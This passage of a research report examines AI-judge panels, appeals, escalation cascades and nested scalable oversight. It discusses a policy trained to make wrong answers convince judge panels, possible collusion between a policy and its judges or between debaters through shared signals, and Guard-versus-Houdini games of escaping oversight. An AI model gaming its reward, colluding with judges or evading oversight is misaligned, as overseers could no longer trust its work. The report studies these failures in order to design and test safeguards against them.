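with a = e(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − e)(1/ρ − 1), where B is the beta function, a standard integral that most statistics software can compute. With e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the chances of three, four and five wrong judges are 6.34%, 5.63% and 5.91%. The majority now errs in 17.9% of cases, hardly better than a single judge.

| Judges, each wrong 20% of the time | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, error correlation 0.5 |
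|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 17.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 16.9% |

Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. When five such judges agree, they are wrong about once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but about once in eleven if the correlation is 0.5.

### How alike the errors are

Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) compared both formulas with real verdicts in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit of judge reliability. They formed panels by running one model several times with some randomness. The independence formula missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. The beta-binomial formula missed by 0.8 and 0.4 points. The researchers estimated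 ρ from the same votes, so the close fit shows that the beta-binomial formula describes these panels well but doesn't test how well it would predict a new panel's accuracy.

On LLMBar, the correlation between repeated runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B had an accuracy of 46.3% with one run, and majority votes over three and five runs gave 47.5% and 48.2%. On a test of 419 pairs, those differences could be due to chance. Five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%, because this judge was wrong more often than right.

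Better judges had fewer of the biases that panel members might share, but they still had some. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the MiniMax models. If every panel member sees the answers in the same order, voting does not remove a position bias they share, so developers should at least vary the order between members.

Repeated runs of one model are the least varied panel possible. Kohli tested a more promising one, with nine judges from seven model families, and converted the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an effective number of votes:

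effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1) × φ)

On the first dataset the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.6. To measure how much the correlation reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated panels whose members kept their own error patterns but erred independently on cases of similar difficulty.

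| Dataset | Best single judge | Nine-judge majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence support another?) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits better?) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (which chatbot answer is better?) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The first three datasets use the majority label of 100 people as the right answer, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority views. But RewardBench has definite answers, and the nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes there too.

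The best judge is also a demanding baseline, because a developer needs known answers to identify it. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. This helps reconcile Kohli's results with those of Verga and colleagues. Kohli says Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average individual judge, and a panel can beat its average member without improving on its best one.

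Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, a study of small models as judges, found almost no gain either. Sixteen judges with at most 14 billion parameters used a reference answer to mark students' solutions as correct or incorrect. The researchers then tested all ten three-judge panels that could be formed from the five most accurate judges. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel added 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824. Picking the best of ten panels would fairly easily produce a gain of that size by luck.

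Choosing judges from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A recusal rule that addresses judges' preference for their own model family can therefore leave a panel whose members still make the same mistakes. In about half of the labels given when all nine judges were wrong, the judges saw a contradiction between two sentences where people saw none.

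More capable judges may share more errors. Goel and colleagues' 2025 study of judges and similar models also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Kohli's panel is consistent with this. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

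### When more judges do help

Other researchers have found larger gains, mostly when they knew something about the judges beyond their votes. *VoirDire* (2026) calibrates judges before combining them, by observing how their verdicts respond to deliberate changes in the material. Using the largest panel instead of the smallest improved its results on 11 of 12 datasets. On the six with binary or preference verdicts, a panel of 20 was 5.5 to 10.1 points more accurate than a panel of two. But the small panels contained randomly chosen judges, so these figures don't show that 20 judges beat the best single judge.

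Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, chose a new panel for each text. They compared ten judges' scores with human experts' scores, and trained a program to predict from a text's length, complexity and subject which judges would be close to the experts. The judges predicted to be most reliable scored the text, and their scores were weighted by predicted reliability. This method agreed with the experts better than any single judge or fixed panel did. Accuracy was highest with five to eight judges and fell slightly with more.

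The result is compatible with Kohli's finding that better vote-counting hardly helps. Kohli weighted each judge by its overall accuracy, which closed almost none of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap, on one dataset. Weights that change with the text use information that an overall accuracy figure lacks. They also require human scores on similar texts, and a developer with plenty of those may have less need for a panel.

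Letting judges discuss a case has produced contradictory results. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had three runs of one model deliberate over whether another model's reasoning was sound, with the same model as moderator. This raised the balanced F1 score of gpt-oss-120b to 82.3, 13.0 points above the best solo score, and that of qwen3.6-27b from 60.7 to 72.5. Panels of different models scored between about 80 and 84, so variety added little. The gain over a solo judge may come partly from extra computation, since three judges and a moderator use much more of it.

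In the *SLMJury* tests, by contrast, debate among three judges lowered accuracy in every configuration. Carro and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when copies of Sonnet had to reach a consensus. Yang, Hou and Yang recorded a rise of 31.7 points when Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, but they warn against trusting this result. Their software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so an unknown part of the rise may come from correcting formatting failures.

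### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

When nobody has the correct answers, developers often treat agreement among judges as a sign the verdicts are sound. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested that inference in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), using answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each of 1,182 answers. The table gives the average correlation between two raters, where 1 means their scores rise and fall together perfectly.

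| Quality scored | Two AI judges | Two people | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (did the answer meet checkable requirements?) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the AI judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but only 58% as much with people. On task quality, where a rater could check the answer against definite requirements, the figure was 88%. The judges therefore seem to share a standard of good language that the human raters didn't hold.

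A larger panel would get closer to people's scores, but only up to a point. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r with each other, and each judge has correlation h with a person, then the average score of K judges has a correlation with that person of

h × √K / √(1 + (K − 1) × r)

For linguistic acceptability, this rises from 0.21 with one judge to 0.30 with five, and cannot exceed 0.35. The average of many people's scores would reach 0.60. Adding judges removes their individual quirks but leaves the standard they share. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that ensembles converged on the judges' shared standard. On a second set of questions, about community health, training judges on human labels made them use more of the scale but barely improved their agreement with people's scores.

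In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and had five AI judges from three companies compare pairs of chatbot answers from 4,000 contests in which a user had already voted. The ranking of the nine chatbots by the judges' majority had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.89 for the rankings by the two best judges.

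Han and Kim also looked at contests in which three cheaper judges, one from each company, all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the user in 15.8% of these contests, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Han and Kim think much of the excess comes from users' mistakes rather than errors the judges share. Each contest had only one vote, and when a user picks the worse answer, three good judges will all disagree with it. In support of this, they found that all three judges were wrong about which of two chatbots users preferred in only one of the 23 pairs with a clear winner. The same problem affects a figure they cite from the Arena Team, which runs the voting site. When twelve judges all chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time.

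Checking one judge's conclusions against another's can still expose a bad judge. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Claude Haiku 4.5 shared, seven of eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were each right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other did not catch the error. A developer without human votes would see two judges agreeing in both cases.

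### Whether a panel is harder to exploit

A policy that has learned one judge's weaknesses may fail against a panel whose members have different weaknesses. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments towards a human judge's cognitive blind spots, and that a jury is a partial remedy. A jury helps when its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but shared biases can make its verdict worse than an individual's.

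Majority voting can amplify a bias that jurors share. The rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues tested had an average effect of 8.6 points. If this effect raised each juror's chance of choosing the manipulated side from 50% to 58.6%, a majority of five jurors voting separately would choose that side 66% of the time, almost doubling the effect. Majority voting did make people more accurate after the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, but those debates were not designed to exploit a bias that the voters shared.

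*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested the strictest kind of panel of AI judges, which accepts an answer only if every member does. The policy, a small Qwen model, answered school mathematics questions without room to reason, so about 80% of its answers were wrong. The judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, had no reference answers.

| Wrong answers that all three judges accept | If errors were independent | Observed |
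|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 44% |
| After the policy trained on its own Qwen judge's verdicts | 47% | 55% |

Before training, the correlation between the judges nearly doubled the panel's false acceptances. After training, the correlation mattered less because each judge alone accepted most of the wrong answers. The policy trained only to satisfy the Qwen judge, but the Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of its wrong answers.

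Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the reward. The share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. The policy had apparently learned what makes a wrong answer look right to language models in general.

An invented example shows why the voting rule doesn't matter much here. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are convincing, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers, and all three accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, unanimous acceptance rises to 72.9% and majority acceptance to 97.2%. Zhou proves this for any rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection,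 provided that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. A stricter rule lowers the initial acceptance rate, but a policy that makes its errors more plausible can still only raise it.

When a single judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the share of wrong answers it accepted on the same kind of question fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This judge could solve 93% of the problems. The remedy requires a judge that can usually find the answer without help, so it is least useful in scalable oversight, where the policy knows more than the judge.

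### Three explanations for the same verdict

Suppose five AI judges all prefer an answer that people think is worse. The judges may share an error, such as missing the line where 9 × 2 becomes 16, and anyone can prove them wrong by pointing to that line. Or they may share a taste, such as a preference for headings and bullet points in a travel blog post. Calculation can't prove a taste wrong, and Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to it. In that case, the developer has to decide whose preferences should count.

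The judges might also be coordinating with the policy. A policy could put a particular phrase in its answers, and judges built from the same model could learn to pass anything that contains it. Collusion and honest mistakes can produce the same verdicts, so each explanation needs its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Norm that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Grade the judges on questions with known answers | Hear the other side, if the critic can find what the judges miss |
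| Shared taste | Compare judges with people as closely as people with each other | None of the four legal norms; Leventhal's representativeness comes closest |
| Coordination with the policy | Remove the suspected signal, or substitute an unrelated judge, and see whether the verdict changes | No one judges their own cause |
| Coordination between debaters | Plant a flaw in one side's case and see whether the other side reports it | Hear the other side, with opposed rewards |

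Recusal reduces the risk of coordination because an unrelated judge is less likely to recognise the signal. It does much less about errors that all models share, and an appeal to a second judge has the same limitation. A critic can expose a shared error if it finds the flaw, but if the judges all mark down a plain style, a critic defending it will probably lose. Developers can correct a shared preference only by having people write the criteria or supply the labels.

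Developers can also create coordination by accident. If they reward judges for agreeing with the rest of the panel, the easiest way to earn the reward is to rely on whatever feature all the judges notice, such as length. Developers can avoid this by rewarding each judge for reaching the correct verdict in cases where it is already known.

### Opposed rewards for debaters

The usual safeguard against debaters ignoring each other's mistakes is to give them opposed rewards. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and each side's case contains one serious flaw. If neither mentions the other's flaw, each wins half the time and expects a reward of 0. If one side points out the other's flaw and wins 90% of the time as a result, its expected reward rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so either side can gain by breaking an agreement to stay silent.

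The safeguard fails if the judge scores each side separately and each debater's reward is its own score. Two debaters that avoid exposing each other's mistakes could then both get 8 out of 10 instead of 5. To keep the rewards opposed, either the judge must compare the sides or the developer must subtract the opponent's score from each debater's own.

Even with zero-sum rewards, the argument depends on the judge recognising a real flaw when a debater points it out. If the judge can't tell real flaws from invented ones, pointing out a real one doesn't improve a debater's chances, and neither side has a reason to look for them. Jiang and colleagues raise the related concern that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which may not lead to the truth. Opposed rewards make the debaters compete at whatever the judge responds to. If the judge responds to rhetoric, both debaters may neglect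 the flaws without colluding.

The argument also assumes that each debater cares only about its own reward in the current debate. If two copies of a model cared instead about their combined reward, it would be zero whoever won, so it would give them no reason to expose each other. Any other aim they shared, such as getting a particular answer past the judge, could then decide what they do. Debaters who meet repeatedly might take turns winning, but they would gain nothing from this unless they wanted something besides the reward.

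Training may also fail to produce the behaviour that the rewards are meant to encourage, because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model has already tried. If both debaters start from the same model and neither ever questions a certain kind of claim, training never rewards questioning it, even though doing so would win. Their silence comes from a shared blind spot, although it looks like collusion.

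The debate experiments of Elasky and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues provide almost no direct evidence about collusion. Their language models followed prompts and were not trained with rewards for winning or losing, so they could not learn to form a pact or learn that breaking one earns more reward. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes two players who each try to win, which rules out collusion.

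A developer could study collusion by planting a flaw in one debater's case and first asking a separate copy of the opponent, outside any debate, whether the case is sound. If the copy finds the flaw but the opponent doesn't report it during the debate, the opponent probably didn't miss it. The developer could then repeat the debate with an unrelated model arguing the same flawed case. If the opponent reports the flaw only against the unrelated model, that would be evidence of coordination, provided the opponent had the same time and instructions in both debates.

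## Appeal to a second judge

Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals can be worth paying for instead of better first hearings because losing parties often know whether the verdict against them was wrong. If they appeal mainly when it was, the higher court hears a small set of cases in which mistakes are common, and it corrects many errors at low cost. Improving trials would mean spending more on every case. This is also why legal systems let the loser start an appeal instead of having the higher court choose which verdicts to review.

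A developer who adds appeals to a grading system has to decide who may appeal, whether the reviewer starts afresh or defers to the first verdict, whether the reviewer may consider new evidence, and who makes the final decision.

### Who may appeal

Suppose a policy produces 50 good answers and 50 bad ones. The first judge errs on 20% of each, so it rejects 10 good answers and accepts 10 bad ones. The table compares two reviewers. One errs on 10% of each kind of answer, independently of the first judge. The other errs on 18%, repeating 16 of the first judge's 20 errors and adding two of its own.

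| Verdicts appealed | Reviews | Independent reviewer: bad accepted, good rejected | Overlapping reviewer: bad accepted, good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Every rejection | 50 | 14, 1 | 11, 8 |
| Every verdict | 100 | 5, 5 | 9, 9 |
| Only the wrong verdicts | 20 | 1, 1 | 8, 8 |

If only the policy can appeal, it will contest only rejections. Of the answers the first judge rejected, the independent reviewer then accepts nine of the ten good ones and four of the 40 bad ones. Total errors fall from 20 to 15, but accepted bad answers rise from 10 to 14. This right of appeal therefore increases total harm if accepting a bad answer is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

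American criminal courts have a similar asymmetry on purpose. A defendant can appeal a conviction, but the prosecution generally can't appeal an acquittal, because the law treats a wrongful conviction as the worse mistake. A developer who worries most about accepting bad answers needs the opposite rule, along with someone who has a reason to appeal acceptances, such as a critic or an opposing debater.

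Letting both sides appeal every verdict brings each kind of error down to five. But the reviewer then decides all 100 cases, so the developer could save money by leaving out the first judge.

The last row shows Shavell's ideal, in which losers appeal all the wrong verdicts and none of the right ones. Twenty reviews then leave two errors, far fewer than reviewing all 100 verdicts does. Real losers would choose less well. If they appealed 80% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones, 32 reviews would leave about seven errors, still fewer than reviewing everything. With the overlapping reviewer, even perfectly chosen appeals leave 16 errors, because that reviewer confirms most of the wrong verdicts.

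### The price of an appeal

A policy that pays nothing to appeal has no reason to be selective, since any reversal of a rejection brings it more reward. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives a condition for fixing this with a fee. Let R_c be the loser's expected return from appealing a wrong verdict, R_n the return from appealing a correct one, c the loser's cost of appealing and f the fee. Losers appeal only wrong verdicts if

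R_c > c + f > R_n

If appeals are so expensive that losers don't contest even wrong verdicts, a subsidy can restore the condition.

Suppose an acceptance is worth 1 unit of reward and the fee is the only penalty for appealing. The independent reviewer reverses 90% of wrong rejections and 10% of right ones, so R_c is 0.9 and R_n is 0.1. If the policy knows whether its answer is good, any fee between 0.1 and 0.9 makes it appeal only wrong rejections. If it instead believes the answer is good with probability q, an appeal earns 0.1 + 0.8q on average before the fee. A fee of 0.5 deters the policy unless it thinks its answer is more likely good than bad, while a fee of 0.3 deters it only when q is below 25%.

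Edward Schwartz objected, in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, that appeal judges could infer something from the appeal itself. If losers appeal only wrong verdicts, the judge could reverse every appealed verdict without reading the case. Shavell's model assumes that judges decide on what happened at trial, and he reports that teachers of civil procedure would find it unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason. An AI reviewer has a practical reason to follow the same rule, because a policy would soon appeal everything if appealing were enough to win. A developer can enforce the rule by mixing appealed verdicts with randomly chosen ones and not telling the reviewer which are which.

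Courts can also screen appeals before hearing them in full. In an example from *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The review revises the chance of reversal to either 10% or 90%. An appellant whose initial chance is 15% should give up, because a full appeal would bring an average benefit of $37,500, well below its cost. These figures imply that a preliminary review is worthwhile when the initial chance is between about 23% and 69%, and that above this range it is better to go straight to a full appeal.

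Only the ratios matter, so the same thresholds apply to a $1 reviewer, a 20-cent screening model and a correction worth $2.50. Shavell would let appellants choose between the two routes because they have the first estimate of their chances. Appellants don't choose perfectly, though. Americans bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and about three-quarters fail, partly because appellants don't pay the costs they impose on the court and the other side.

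Appeals can improve even verdicts that nobody contests. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal leads judges to make better decisions. A fixed AI judge can't respond to that threat. A developer could train the judge to avoid reversals, but it would then learn to predict the reviewer's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

### How much the reviewer should defer

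American appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, or *de novo*, but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. An AI reviewer usually reads the same text as the first judge, so this reason doesn't apply. But the first verdict is still evidence about the answer, and a reviewer that ignores it loses information.

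Let e be the first judge's error rate, and let p be the reviewer's confidence, from its own reading alone, that the first verdict is wrong. If the two judges err independently and both kinds of error are equally harmful, then

odds that the verdict is wrong = p/(1 − p) × e/(1 − e)

The reviewer should reverse when these odds exceed 1, which happens when p is greater than 1 − e. If the first judge is right 80% of the time, the reviewer should be more than 80% sure before it reverses. A reviewer that is right 90% of the time on every case can therefore impose its own view, while one that is right 70% of the time should never reverse, so it shouldn't hear appeals on those cases. When the judges tend to make the same errors, this formula isn't enough to settle a disagreement, which needs closer study.

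Arunkumar's results suggest that the reviewer should check both whether the stated reasons are true and whether changing the facts cited in the verdict would alter the outcome.

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that civil-law appeal courts can re-examine the facts and admit new evidence, as well as reconsider the record. New evidence could be especially useful for AI judges, because a reviewer that reads exactly what the first judge read is likely to make the same mistakes. In a dispute over whether a program works, for example, the new evidence could be an input that crashes it. However, a party may save its best evidence for the appeal, so a developer might admit only evidence that answers a reason given in the first verdict.

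*AppellateGen* also tests how well language models handle such appeals. It contains 7,351 Chinese cases, of which the appeal court reversed 10.7%. Models read the first judgment and any new facts, then predicted whether the court would affirm or reverse, with accuracy from 35% to 67%. If the test cases had the same mix as the full collection, always predicting that the court would affirm would have been 89.3% accurate. In that case, even the best model must have wrongly predicted a reversal in at least 22% of all cases, so the models predicted reversals far too often.

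### Asking the same model again

The cheapest way to review a verdict is to call the same judge again. Biskupski and Kleber tried this with six models and three prompts for the initial verdict. The second call gave the model the original task and the judge's full output, and instructed it to check the reasoning and correct any errors. Nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt did worse after the review. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in average F1, while the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B lost the most. Qwen also made many more formatting mistakes on the harder material.

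Biskupski and Kleber connect this to earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models often make their answers worse when asked to review them without outside feedback. The request may suggest to the model that something is wrong. Newer models may do better. The reviewers also saw the first verdict, and the experiment had no version that hid it. Comparing the two versions would show whether the problem is the model's limited ability or its reaction to its own earlier answer.

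In a more recent example, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which an AI model tested its own engineering code and submitted it, but the code was wrong. In 28.5% of them, the tests contained the same error as the code. When separate agents wrote and tested the code, the chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any model that tested its own work. This trial was exploratory, but it suggests that a reviewer should work out what a correct answer requires before seeing somebody else's attempt.

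### Escalating when the judge is unsure

A system can send a case to a stronger judge whenever the first judge's confidence is low, without waiting for a party to complain. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The judges compare pairs of answers, and the aim is to match the preference of most human annotators.

The method needs a trustworthy measure of confidence. When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers, the probability it gave to its own verdict differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of about 22 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. Jung and colleagues therefore simulate several annotators. They show the judge a few past choices by one person and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with examples from other people. They use the average probability for the winning answer as the confidence.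 With five simulated annotators, the average gap fell to 9.5 points.

The system then works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerable chance that the calibration goes wrong, δ.
2. People label a set of calibration cases, 500 in the main experiment.
3. For each judge, the system starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and gradually lowers it. At each threshold λ, it calculates an upper bound on the disagreement rate among the cases that clear it. It keeps the lowest threshold reached before the bound rises above α.
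4. A new case goes to the cheapest judge. If that judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case moves to the next judge.
5. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold satisfies

P(the judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The upper bound protects against calibration sets that, by chance, make the judge look more reliable than it is. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 calibration cases clear a threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 16 of them, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, which is above α, so the threshold fails. With 12 disagreements, the bound is about 9% and the threshold passes.

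Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 met it in only 47.5% of splits when its threshold was chosen from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper bound, and in none when it judged every case.

But the cascade gave verdicts on only 55.7% of cases, so the developer had to leave out the rest or find someone else to judge them. More than half of the verdicts came from the two cheaper models. With an 80% target on a set of chatbot conversations, the cascade gave verdicts on 79.1% of cases, and the cheaper models decided 88.1% of those.

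The guarantee covers agreement with people, who may be wrong. It is an average over all the cases the system decides, so it doesn't ensure agreement on any particular verdict or type of question. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed evaluation but not for training, which changes the policy's answers.

The method also assumes that disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, checked this on 500 additional examples and found that agreement with people didn't always increase with confidence. They instead train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Training penalises the network unless it scores cases where the judge agreed with people higher, by some margin γ, than cases where it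 didn't.

They prove a bound on how often the network will put new pairs in the wrong order:

expected ranking error ≤ training error at margin γ + complexity term

The complexity term shrinks as the margin γ or the number of training pairs grows, but a wider margin is harder to achieve, so the method adjusts γ during training. Jin and colleagues report that cascades using this score meet their agreement targets more often. The bound limits ranking errors without ruling them out, so the original assumption can still fail. The new score also requires more calls to the judge, which must answer once for every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. With five examples from each of five annotators, that makes 155 calls per case, compared with five for the simpler method.

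### Stronger judges that make the same mistakes

A cascade can save money without making verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested cascades that begin with a decision model, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. They used TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider to apply grading criteria to essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. The test had 5,003 judgments in nine groups, with human labels for comparison.

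LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models but were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons with each. A cascade passes the decision model's uncertain cases to an LLM. The best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, and using more expensive LLMs as the fallback gained at most 1.7 points. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds using the correct answers.

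A cascade can beat its fallback judge only on cases that the first judge keeps and gets right but the fallback would have gotten wrong. There were few such cases because the judges tended to be wrong on the same ones. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

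Some of these errors may be differences in grading convention. On six of the seven groups graded by levels, Jev and all the LLM judges gave lower marks on average than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed habits missing from the written criteria. A stronger judge can't correct that, because it has no information about those habits either. Escalation helps most when the next judge has a different source of information, such as a tool that runs the code or a person who knows the convention.

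### Doubt and objection

Escalation and appeals find different errors, because escalation relies on the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty and an appeal relies on what the loser knows about the case. In the example with 100 answers, suppose the first judge is unsure about 25, which include 8 of its 20 errors. Sending those 25 to the independent reviewer leaves two or three errors among them, but the other 12 errors go unnoticed because the judge was confident. A loser who knows that the answer was good can appeal an error of this kind.

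But the reviewer must then be willing to reverse the verdict, and Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that another AI judge often won't be. The judges they tested repeated the first judge's most confident errors when nobody argued against the verdict. An appeal that points to the mistaken line or supplies a failing test might do better than one that only asks for another opinion, which would probably fail in the same way.

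No published experiment appears to have tested an appeal in Shavell's sense, in which a policy or critic chooses which verdicts to contest and another judge reviews them. Kim and Khashabi's follow-up challenges come fairly close, but the researchers chose the disputes and the model reconsidered its own answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges that run checks before deciding, covers systems in which several agents raise objections before the verdict, so no agent has to decide whether a verdict is worth contesting.

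The missing experiment would be simple to run on questions with known answers. A developer could give the reviewer three equally large sets of verdicts, one chosen by the losing parties, one made up of the verdicts the first judge was least sure of, and one chosen at random. If the losing parties' set doesn't contain more wrong verdicts than the other two, Shavell's reason for letting losing parties appeal doesn't hold for AI models. Charging them a fee to appeal in some runs would show whether it makes them more selective.

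### Chains of overseers

A stronger reviewer is useful only if the developer can trust it. In nested oversight, a trusted weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from escaping oversight, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

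p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of these probabilities. More steps make each gap smaller but add more places where the chain can fail.

In one example, the target Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it at the game. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 18% of the time. With three, each succeeds 55% of the time and the chain 16%, so two steps are best. If a Houdini beats an equally capable Guard more often than not, extra steps don't help.

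| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|
| Debate, with the judge as Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where villagers look for a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A role-played escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge can win half the time by guessing. Success fell further when the gap was larger. The models were also prompted to deceive. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a flaw that one Guard misses may carry over to the next.

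An appeal can still succeed after the first judge makes a mistake, because a good reviewer can correct it. In a chain of nested oversight, however, one failure is enough to put an untrustworthy model in charge of the next step.

### Reviewing the critics and deciding last

People could also keep the final decision by reviewing arguments instead of answers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level of criticism is easier to judge. They recruited 32 graduates and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each subject. A critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own. At the next level, someone reads two such critiques along with the original answers, and so on.

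| What people worked from | Correct, English reading | Correct, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Two answers | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Two critiques as well | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Two critiques of critiques as well | 67.2% | 93.8% |
| Best majority vote with about the same total effort as the row above | 63.3% | 91.2% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but the people at the top also benefited from the work of everyone below them. The last row is a fairer comparison because it puts the same total effort into more people working at a lower level and voting. Criticism scored 3.9 points higher than voting in English and 2.6 points higher in mathematics, but that is a difference of only two to three questions out of 64, so the evidence that criticism is better is weak.

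People then worked on harder questions, with answers and critiques written by AI models. On the mathematics questions, people alone were right 43.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 63.3%. People who read two of Qwen's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70.3%. Adding another level of critique lowered their accuracy to 65.6%, but on the English questions the extra level helped. People can apparently improve on the work of a model that is better than they are, but a longer record doesn't reliably help them.

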